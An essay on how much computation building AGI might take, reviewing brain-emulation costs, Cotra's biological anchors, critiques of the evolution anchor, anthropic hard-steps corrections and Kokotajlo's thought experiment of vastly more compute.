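| Model of a neuron | What it includes | FLOP per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for all neurons |
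|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | A running total that leaks away and triggers a spike at a threshold | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Separate currents through the membrane | 300 to 1,200 | 3 × 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | The same, with separate branches of the cell | 1,500 to 6,000 | 10^17 to 5 × 10^17 |

These totals leave out the synapses, which often take more computation to simulate than the neurons. Most simulations update every synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that means 10^18 to 10^19 updates a second. The website for the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* therefore estimates that a human-scale simulation would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 million gigabytes of memory. The arithmetic would take 25,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and the memory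 would take 12,500 to 37,500. Moving data between so many chips could slow the simulation further.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that computing only when a spike arrives would reduce the computation needed by several orders of magnitude. Chips designed for this exist, but most simulation software doesn't support it, and the reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once. In 2024, researchers used 14,000 ordinary graphics chips for a simplified human-scale brain model.

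That model showed that a computer can handle a problem of this size, but it wasn't a copy of anyone's brain. Even the five-compartment version whose computing needs Zanichelli and colleagues estimated cannot form new long-term memories. Copying a particular brain would first require a map of it, and the largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Researchers also need recordings of living neurons to set the model's parameters, and nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal, even a worm with 300. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general estimate of the computation needed to fit a model to such data. Emulation might avoid the computation needed to train a mind, but it would require measurements that more computing power cannot replace.

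### The lifetime anchor

All the figures so far are rates for running a mind. To estimate the total needed to produce one, a simple approach is to count the computation a brain does while it grows up and learns:

10^15 FLOP/s × 30 years × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 10^24 FLOP

At 2026 chip rental prices, this much computation would cost $1.7 million. Meta used nearly 40 times as much computation to train Llama 3.1 405B, which falls well short of AGI.

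Counting only the computation of a child's learning leaves out what a newborn inherits through the genome. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, argues that natural selection tuned the brain's layout, learning rules, motivation, attention and course of development over hundreds of millions of generations. Leaving this out is like counting the computation of one training run but not the earlier work of finding a good network and a good way to train it.

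People need far less experience than machines to learn. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, while AlphaStar, an AI that plays the game, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Without the brain's inherited way of learning, a neural network would learn much less from 30 years of experience than a person does.

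Byrnes thinks there is less to find than this suggests, and that a small team could work out much of the brain's inherited design by trial and error. If he is right about that, and right that 10^14 FLOP/s is enough, 30 years of learning would cost around $160,000. Thousands of organisations could afford that, so the obstacle would have to be that nobody knows the learning method. More hardware would help only by making the search for that method cheaper.

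Cotra kept the lifetime calculation as one of her "biological anchors", but raised the result to allow for human designs being less efficient than evolved ones. This gave a median of 10^27 FLOP, which rose to 10^28 when she gave less weight to low totals that looked implausible.

### Model size, data and the wait for feedback

Cotra was estimating what it would take to train "transformative AI", which she describes as AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. She expects it to need the ability to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She gives the most weight to anchors that combine the brain's rate with what researchers know about training neural networks. Her formula is:

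training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the rate at which the model runs. H is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI explains as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse. Cotra measures it in seconds of the model's experience. N is the number of stretches of this length the model needs. Cotra's central estimate is N = 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters increases the data by about 74%.

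She works through a small case, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters, running at 10^11 FLOP/s. A person needs about an hour to learn a new game, so H is 3,600 seconds:

N = 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10

10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Cotra put the cost at $200 million in 2020. At the 2026 rental price it would be about $35 million.

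For transformative AI, she sets F at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient designs. Ordinary networks do between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter for each second they run at human speed. Dividing F by about 30 FLOP per parameter gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain. With that many parameters, the formula requires about 6.5 × 10^14 stretches of experience.

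Cotra is least sure about H, the length of each stretch. Making H a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more computation. A language model gets feedback on every token it predicts, so H can be as short as a second. An AI learning to run a company might have to wait years to find out whether a decision was good. She thinks efficient learning may also take long stretches to acquire, because evolution could select for an animal's way of learning only through how the animal fared over months or years.

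Several techniques can shorten the wait. A model can imitate people who already know what works in the long run, or people can reward steps that usually lead to good results. The model can also learn short steps of reasoning and then chain them together. Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20 minutes. Imitation and human feedback, like training on human writing, make the method rely less on brute force.

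| Anchor | Horizon | Cotra's median, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Not used | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 |

She calculated the last four medians from a range of values for each term. Putting only her central values into the formula gives totals 2 to 20 times higher, a small difference compared with the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long horizons. All the medians are for the methods of 2020, and a better method would need fewer operations. Her evolution anchor is higher still, at 10^41 operations.

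The genome anchor keeps the brain's rate and the long horizon but greatly reduces the number of parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and Cotra supposes that a model might need only one parameter per byte. The reasoning is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, not through all possible brains. But such a model would do more than ten million FLOP per parameter every second, at least 10,000 times as many as an ordinary network. Cotra doubts that researchers could design one quickly, since they might have to work out how genes build a brain or invent something equally good. She finds it more plausible that the genome's size shows how much a model has to learn over long horizons, and that it could learn the rest over short ones. The low parameter count would then save computation without anyone having to copy the genome's design.

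### Mistaking the brain's speed for the cost of AGI

A common way to forecast when AGI will become affordable is to plot the computing power that a fixed sum buys each year and find the year when it matches the brain's. Carlsmith names Moravec and Kurzweil as the best-known forecasters who emphasised this comparison. Both recognised that AGI would also need software and gave further arguments about it, but people who repeat the forecast often leave those arguments out.

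The crossing date shows at most when someone could afford to run a suitable program, and producing one can take far more computing than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much.

A machine that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would match Carlsmith's figure for the brain. It would take 30 years to perform the unadjusted lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP, 300 million years to reach Cotra's short-horizon median, and 3 × 10^15 years to reach her long-horizon median. Buying more machines would shorten the wait but raise the cost, and the number needed can't be worked out from the price of one brain-speed computer.

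## Estimating the need from biological evolution

Evolution is the closest precedent for the brute-force approach, because it produced human intelligence without any understanding of how intelligence works. If variation and selection could find such a mind by blind search, a computer that repeated the search should find one too, given enough operations.

### Two arguments from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that people often confuse. The first is that if a process with no foresight produced intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. Hans Moravec argued this way in the 1970s, pointing out that birds, bats and insects had shown flight to be possible long before people flew. This argument includes no estimate of the computing power required.

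The other argument is that people will eventually have computers fast enough to repeat the search that natural selection carried out. They would use genetic algorithms, programs that copy candidate solutions with random changes and keep the copies that score best. To judge this argument, we need to know how much searching evolution did.

Both arguments assume that producing intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. DNA has four letters, so 10^40 trials could test every possible genome only up to a length of 66 letters, and real genomes have millions or billions. Evolution therefore succeeded only because small changes often led to slightly better animals, which could then change again. Someone repeating the search would need a kind of program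 that small changes can also improve.

### Shulman and Bostrom's count

Someone trying to evolve an AI would need to reproduce only part of what evolution did. Computers already run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that gives cells energy. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They also reason that testing a candidate would take far more computation than generating it, because the test has to simulate a brain developing, learning and acting. This makes the number of neurons a better guide to the computation needed than the number of animals.

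They estimate that 10^19 insects are alive and generously assume each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons. Multiplying by ten to account for all other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than life, so it must handle the equivalent of 10^34 neurons in real time. The cost then depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs:

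| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley with many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

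Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS for a run lasting one year. The upper end agrees with the table, but their own inputs give a lower end of about 10^34. The table's last column gives the totals.

They concluded that a straightforward repeat of evolution was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer of the time did 10^16 operations a second, and they thought another century of improvement at the usual pace would not close the gap.

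### How Cotra reached 10^41

Cotra used a simpler calculation for her evolution anchor. Nuño Sempere quotes it in full in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022). She multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that all animals were doing at any one moment:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The animals are nematodes, tiny worms that live in enormous numbers in soil and water. Cotra took a nematode as her "average ancestor" and assumed that the number of such small animals has stayed about the same throughout. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, but humans have numbered in the billions for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

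Her figure of 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode is consistent with her estimate for people. The best-studied nematode has about 300 neurons and 7,000 synapses, so her figure works out to between one and two FLOP/s per synapse. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain works out to between one and ten FLOP/s per synapse.

Her figure for time is rounded down. She dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, which is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, and elsewhere in the same passage she speaks of about a billion years, which is 3.2 × 10^16. The other two factors are much less certain. Changing one assumption at a time, and otherwise keeping Cotra's numbers, gives:

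| Assumption changed | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 10^41 |
| Exactly 600 million years | 1.9 × 10^41 |
| A billion years | 3.2 × 10^41 |
| 10^20 nematodes, the low end of the range she cites | 10^40 |
| 10^22 nematodes, the high end | 10^42 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons, each costing as much as a worm's | 3 × 10^42 |
| 1,000 FLOP/s for each of a worm's neurons | 3 × 10^42 |
| A Hodgkin–Huxley model of each of a worm's neurons | 4 × 10^45 |

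The time is off by half an order of magnitude at most. The amount of detail per neuron matters far more and accounts for most of the gap between Cotra's total and the upper part of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), an online reply to the writer Scott Alexander, argues that what individual nematodes compute has no bearing on how humans evolved, so a total made up almost entirely of nematodes is meaningless. This is largely right about the worms of the past few hundred million years, which belong to a separate branch of the family tree. But the early ancestors of humans were also tiny wormlike animals, and evolution needed large numbers of them to try out changes.

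Counting only the human branch gives a much lower estimate. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago. If ten million individuals were alive at any given time since then, each with a brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s, they did about 2 × 10^36 FLOP in total, 50,000 times less than Cotra's figure. Even this is an overestimate, because early brains were smaller. However, a search that used only this much computation would have to start from a program as capable as an ape, which nobody knows how to write.

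### The cost of a simulated world

An animal's neurons respond to what it sees, smells and touches, so a simulation of evolution also has to compute the animal's surroundings. Sempere compares this with training AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which requires a computer to keep track of the board as well as run the network. He therefore thinks Cotra's figure is too low, possibly by many orders of magnitude.

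His two examples of simulated worlds take surprisingly little compute. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft does about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer built for weather forecasting does about 6 × 10^16. Running that supercomputer for Cotra's 10^16 seconds would add only 6 × 10^32 FLOP to her estimate of 10^41. But a weather model divides the air into blocks that may be kilometres wide, and it contains no food, predators or soil.

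Simulating the environment would double the total if it took as much computation as the brains do, 10^25 FLOP/s. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, enough to run one copy of Minecraft for every patch five metres by five. This might be adequate for animals the size of a dog. But each patch would also hold 50 million nematodes, and if every worm needed its own copy, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The environment therefore adds a negligible amount if the computation depends on the area of the world, but an enormous amount if it depends on the number of animals.

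Ahuja and Schmidt collected the published corrections and their sizes in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023). They spent about 20 hours trying to improve on Sempere's figures and gave up. The evolution anchor was attractive because it rested on what actually happened. One could instead look for the simplest world in which intelligence would evolve and estimate the computation needed to simulate it, but as they point out, the result would rest on a guess about what evolution might have needed.

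In her review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin lists three things a repeat of evolution would need besides simulated neurons: a complex environment, simulated bodies to connect the brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs as broad as the one evolution explored. Lin doesn't expect the environment to hold up progress, though running it might take a significant share of the computation. Specifying the range of brain designs may be harder, because a brain's wiring is more complicated than an artificial network's and changes during life, and researchers don't know how to describe all the possibilities. If the range they choose contains no design capable of general intelligence, the search will fail however long it runs.

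### Counting cells, atoms and sunlight

Some estimates include everything that living things do, so that nothing important can be left out. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, quotes one by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, which starts from DNA. There are about 10^31 cells on Earth, mostly bacteria, with around a million letters of DNA each. If they copy themselves every 10^6 seconds (about 12 days), then over three billion years:

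10^31 cells × 10^6 letters × 10^17 seconds ÷ 10^6 seconds = 10^48 copying operations

Adding the work of reading DNA and making proteins brings the total to about 10^50 chemical steps. This is not equivalent to 10^50 FLOP, because copying one letter of DNA is much simpler than multiplying two numbers. It is also unclear why someone evolving an AI would have to repeat these steps. Baum gives a partial reason, that early evolution shaped how genomes are organised, and this organisation may make later improvements easier to find. But an engineer would need to copy that organisation only once and would not have to simulate three billion years of bacteria.

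A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose estimated the computation needed to simulate evolution at the level of atoms. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the calculation starts with 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment, and allows one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary and think one FLOP per atom is far too low. They are right that it is too low, because simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, which would add at least 15 orders of magnitude. No one has given a good reason to think that intelligence depends on the movement of individual atoms, so these totals are of little use for planning.

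Ege Erdil worked from energy instead. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates the same amount into space. At the temperature of space, 3 kelvin, the Landauer limit would allow that energy to erase about 10^47 bits. Erdil then made four deductions:

- 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- 4 to 5 because real systems work far above the Landauer limit
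- 2 to 3 because evolution uses little of the Earth's energy
- 2 because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The total falls to 10^43 if all the deductions take their largest values and rises to 10^46 if they take their smallest. Alexander's 2026 look back at Cotra's report gives her evolution anchor as 10^45, but her own figure is 10^41.

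Ahuja and Schmidt adapted this method by assuming that the Earth does no more computing per joule than a human does. They reasoned that this should be a safe assumption because most sunlight powers no information processing. They got an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the energy the brain consumes, and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using all the food a person eats. Their best guesses were far lower, at 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37 FLOP.

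The method as described gives a much larger number than 6 × 10^40 FLOP. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The Earth receives 4 × 10^33 joules of sunlight in a billion years, enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The figure falls to 6 × 10^40 only if about one joule in three million goes into computing. That fraction is reasonable, because photosynthesis captures roughly a thousandth of the sunlight, animals eat only part of what plants produce, and nervous systems use only part of what animals eat. But nobody knows the fraction well, and it accounts for almost all the uncertainty in the estimate, since physicists know the energy supply accurately. The agreement with Cotra's 10^41 is therefore weak support for the estimate.

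### How much engineers could save

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and intelligence is often a poor way to achieve that. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it can benefit from what it has learned. Much of the selection in nature also acts on traits unrelated to thinking, as when parasites and immune systems evolve in response to each other.

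Shulman and Bostrom list several ways an engineer could avoid this waste. The engineer could choose which simulated creatures reproduce by giving them intelligence tests that get harder as the population improves. The engineer could also stop producing mutations that have always been fatal, use the effects of one mutation to predict those of similar ones, and step in when a population got stuck with a design that small changes couldn't improve. If an hour of well-chosen problems revealed as much about a creature as 30 years of its life, testing it would take about 260,000 times less computing.

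AI developers already use a better search method than mutation. When they train a neural network, they calculate how a small change in each of its billions of parameters would affect the result, then adjust all the parameters together. Evolution relies on trial and error, with changes kept or lost depending on which animals survive. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher whose criticism Ahuja and Schmidt include, thinks evolutionary methods are so inefficient by comparison that Cotra should have given the evolution anchor a weight of 3% in her forecast instead of 10%.

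Carl Shulman noted in the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that some things, such as fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, are hard for evolution but fairly easy for people. People can plan and use theory, and the intermediate steps in their work don't all have to survive and reproduce.

These are good reasons to expect some savings, but they don't show how large the savings would be. Shulman and Bostrom write that, for all anyone knows, the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Reducing Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP by these amounts leaves 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. A single H100 could perform 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds. Since nobody has evolved AGI with that much computation, no method people have tried saves 25 orders of magnitude on Cotra's figure. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that savings would make the computation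 feasible.

Yampolskiy's review gives some evidence that ordinary genetic algorithms would not greatly reduce the computing needed. He looked for cases where a genetic algorithm had written, from scratch, software that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour, and as of 2018 he had found none. One system needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and about six million to produce one that printed "I love all humans". Code is hard to evolve because most random changes to a working program break it. Neural networks tolerate small changes much better, so this evidence is less relevant to a project that evolves networks.

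An estimator who subtracts ten orders of magnitude for better methods should name the methods and say who would know how to build them. For example, designing an intelligence test that can guide creatures from worm to human level may require a working theory of intelligence.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets that have life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it here is evidence that it isn't. The same reasoning doesn't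 work for intelligence, because no one could live on a planet where it had failed to evolve.

The estimate also depends on the chance of success, because 10^41 is the computation needed for one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected total is 10^41 divided by p. If p is one in a thousand, the total is 10^44. If p is one in 10^1000, the total is 10^1041, which is more than any computer could ever perform.

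Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a story in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms for heads, or a thousand for tails. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist, so heads and tails remain equally likely until you see your room number. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour possibilities in which more people exist, so you think tails is 100 times as likely as heads.

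Now suppose you learn that your room is one of the first ten. Everyone would have such a room after heads, but only 1% would after tails. Heads is now 100 times as likely as tails under the first rule, and the two are equally likely under the second.

The self-indication assumption strongly supports the argument from evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more observers in our position, so this rule favours easy evolution over the one-in-10^1000 case by a factor of 10^1000, which no realistic evidence from biology could outweigh. The rule doesn't imply that intelligence evolves on every suitable planet, because then many civilisations would have arisen before ours and some might have reached the Earth. Shulman and Bostrom think it allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, in which case the correction to 10^41 would be modest.

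Many people distrust a rule that settles a biological question with so little biological evidence. More strangely, the rule implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one.

Under the self-sampling assumption, we can't infer anything about p from the fact that humans evolved, but we can from other facts about evolution. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence independently of humans. Our existence didn't depend on these animals being intelligent, so getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain is probably not extraordinarily hard.

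This evidence doesn't establish how likely the first and last steps toward human-level intelligence were. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, which may have been a product of great luck, perhaps because its neurons happened to suit larger brains. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, which could mean that the last step is hard, or only that the first species to take it filled the niche and drove its rivals extinct.

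### Hard steps and the six orders of magnitude

The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our evolution that intelligent life is probably rare. The average time evolution takes to produce intelligence could be anything from far less to far more than the lifetime of a habitable planet. If it were far less, intelligence would probably have appeared early in the Earth's history. But it took most of the time available, since the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. Carter concluded that the average is probably far longer than the Earth will stay habitable, and that the Earth is a lucky exception.

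In this model, evolution has to pass several "hard steps" in order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. The chance of finishing n such steps within a time T is proportional to T^n. This limits how many there can have been. The Earth has perhaps 5.5 billion habitable years in all and humans appeared with 1.1 billion left. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that would finish at least that early is

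(4.4 ÷ 5.5)^7 ≈ 0.21

With 20 steps it would be about 1%. Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence against long chains of extremely unlikely events, but not against a few such events. The model also implies that hard steps occur at roughly even intervals on planets where intelligence evolves, so probably no more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

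Erdil's correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which Ahuja and Schmidt report, comes from the same formula. He took the success rate from a model by Robin Hanson of how visible, expanding civilisations would be spread through space, in which one arises for about every 10^20 planets. Simulating 10^20 separate Earths would raise the cost from 10^41 to 10^61. But a comment by John Schulman pointed out that many short searches are much less useful than one long one. A simulated world has no dying Sun, so its owner can let a single run continue. Because the chance of success grows as T^n, raising it from one in 10^20 to near certainty takes a run about 10^(20/n) times longer. Hanson's best estimate is about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve:

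| Hard steps | Run must be longer by | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 million times | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 times | 2 × 10^44 |
| 12 | 50 times | 5 × 10^42 |

The lowest number of steps gives a correction of slightly more than six orders of magnitude, and Hanson's best estimate gives a little over three. With a single hard step, the correction would be the full 20 orders of magnitude.

Erdil also gives a reason to make no correction. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed in the last ten million years, and hard steps come hundreds of millions of years apart, then the last hard step probably happened before those abilities began to develop. Shulman similarly thinks that early hard steps, such as the origin of cells with many parts working together, matter less to AI designers, who already have computers. Both arguments hold only if the simulation can start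 after the last hard step. A search that begins with the first neurons, as Cotra's does, would have to get through any hard steps that came later.

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online discussion of Erdil's problem, one participant suggested that evolution might equally have been unlucky, in which case the range should widen by about one order of magnitude in each direction. Evolution on Earth may have been slow by chance, but the selection effect removes only the planets where evolution failed, so it makes the surviving histories look easier than they were.

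The hard-steps model is disputed. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that humans may be the probable outcome of life and the planet changing together. If so, improbable events would not be needed to explain why intelligence took so long to evolve, and the estimate would need little correction for luck.

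### In what sense 10^41 is an upper bound

Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation evolution took and the computation people would need to evolve intelligence on a computer. For a faithful repeat of evolution, 10^41 is closer to a minimum, because it covers the neurons but leaves out the world, the bodies and any failed attempts. It can be an upper bound only for the method of producing AGI that needs the least computation, and only if evolution on Earth was not extremely lucky and people can search at least as efficiently as natural selection did, in a world that takes little computation to simulate.

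Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends this kind of use in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He finds Cotra's method valuable even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. Sempere had also found the evolution anchor persuasive as a limit, because he accepts that anyone who used as much computation as evolution did would probably get something as intelligent as a human. An error in the anchor therefore mattered to him, even though it hardly affects Cotra's overall forecast.

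Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), confirms that the evolution anchor has little effect on the forecast. Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and removing them barely changes her result. The critic who objected to the worms replies that this doesn't defend the method, because if one of its numbers is meaningless, there is reason to doubt the others. The objection is weaker if 10^41 is used only as a limit, since a limit can be very loose and still be true.

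Ahuja and Schmidt illustrate how loose the estimate from evolution may be. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as Cotra's population of worms performs in two seconds. That much computation produced a program that can write essays and computer code, while two seconds of worm life contributed nothing noticeable to evolution. Human text and a better search method made most of the difference, so we can infer little from the comparison about how much computation a search without them would need.

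A cautious upper estimate can start from 10^41 but should leave some probability above it. Another three or four orders of magnitude would cover Hanson's best estimate of the hard steps, and simulating the world in detail for every small animal could add seven or more. Even a computation of 10^41, done in a year on a rod-logic machine, would take more power than the sunlight reaching the Earth. For most practical purposes, the exact upper limit therefore matters less than whether a method that needs less computation works.

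## What the computing power would be used to run

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) tried to work out what people could do with an enormous amount of computing power. He imagined a "Compute Fairy" visiting the Earth in 2016 and making every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and communication to match. Over the next five years, AI researchers have only the ideas they had in reality. But they can use 10^35 FLOP to train their versions of GPT-3 and AlphaStar, each of which actually took about 10^23.

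Kokotajlo sketched five projects and gave a 90% chance that the scenario would produce transformative AI by the end of 2020. Transformative AI here means AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, so a project could qualify without producing AGI. The projects are a good test of the brute-force argument's third premise, that people can set up a method without first solving the problem it is meant to solve. Each project needs something besides computing power, and in most cases Kokotajlo doesn't explain where it would come from.

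### Larger training runs

AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, has about 10^8 parameters. OmegaStar would be the same kind of program with ten million times as many, or roughly one for each synapse in a human brain. Kokotajlo estimates that training it to play StarCraft as well as AlphaStar would take at most 10^30 FLOP. He would then train it for as long on each of the 30,000 games in the online store Steam, for a total of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The remaining computing power would be used to train it to predict text, images and video, and to chat with the public.

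The games would test success in most of OmegaStar's training, but they would not test general ability. Kokotajlo hopes that a model this large would carry skills from one game to another, but he says only that "maybe" it would. Some people he consulted worried that larger models of this type might play worse.

Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model that has 10^17 parameters, nearly a million times as many as GPT-3, and trains on 10^17 tokens of text, audio and video. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 6 × 10^34 FLOP. People then write a library of small jobs for the model, such as splitting a vague question into precise ones or checking a claim against a web search. They combine these jobs into what Kokotajlo calls a bureaucracy, in which some calls to the model divide up a task and others do the pieces. Finally, they run 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, copy the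 best ones with changes, and repeat this for 50,000 generations:

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 calls × 10^17 parameters × 6 FLOP = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

A reader pointed out that running a model takes 2 FLOP per parameter, which lowers the total to 5 × 10^34. But the formula assumes that each call handles a single token. A more realistic 1,000 tokens per call raises the total to 5 × 10^37, 500 times the whole budget. People also have to decide which bureaucracies are "best" after the equivalent of three years' work, and Kokotajlo doesn't say how.

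The language model would run out of data well before that. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that between 4 × 10^14 and 2 × 10^16 tokens will be available by 2030, counting images, video and repeated passes over the same material. GPT-7 would need 5 to 250 times as many. Epoch AI calculates that this supply could support efficient training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Even the upper figure is 0.2% of 10^35 FLOP.

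Extra computation can partly make up for missing data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the usual training recipe, adding parameters or passes over the text eventually made the model worse at predicting new text, because it fitted the details of its training text too closely. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers got better results by penalising large parameter values about 30 times as strongly as usual, and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models.

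These improvements also level off. The researchers estimate that their best recipe, given unlimited computation, would match the usual recipe trained on about five times as much data. That would close GPT-7's data gap only if the highest estimate of the data supply is right, and that estimate already assumes training on all of the data ten times. They also report that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computation developers spend on this kind of training grows fourfold each year.

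Models can also generate their own training data. This works well when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in programming, where a computer can run the code, and in mathematics, where it can check the steps. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data would take about as much computation as training on it, which would double the total. Where the check is unreliable, however, extra computation may stop improving the data, and a model that learns mostly from other models' output may get worse. Computation can therefore replace human data in subjects that have a good test of success, but nobody has a good test that quickly shows whether a research problem was worth choosing.

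### Simulated evolution and simulated engineering

Crystal Nights, named after a short story, is for people who suspect that neural networks lack some ingredient that evolution produced. Programmers would build a virtual world the size of a planet, stock it with simple creatures whose genomes are pieces of code, and let them evolve for up to a billion simulated years. Cotra estimates that this would take 10^41 FLOP, a million times the computing budget, so Kokotajlo suggests shortcuts. The programmers could start with land animals that already have large brains, make brains require few resources to grow, and let creatures pass on what they learn to their offspring. They could also place monoliths around the world that give out food whenever a creature solves a reasoning puzzle.

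The monoliths provide a goal to select for, but evolution would favour whatever gets the food with the least effort. A creature that memorises the answers, or steals food from one that has solved the puzzle, eats as well as a creature that reasons. The programmers would have to keep changing the puzzles to prevent this, and judge from the creatures' behaviour whether they were becoming more intelligent or only better at the monoliths' puzzles.

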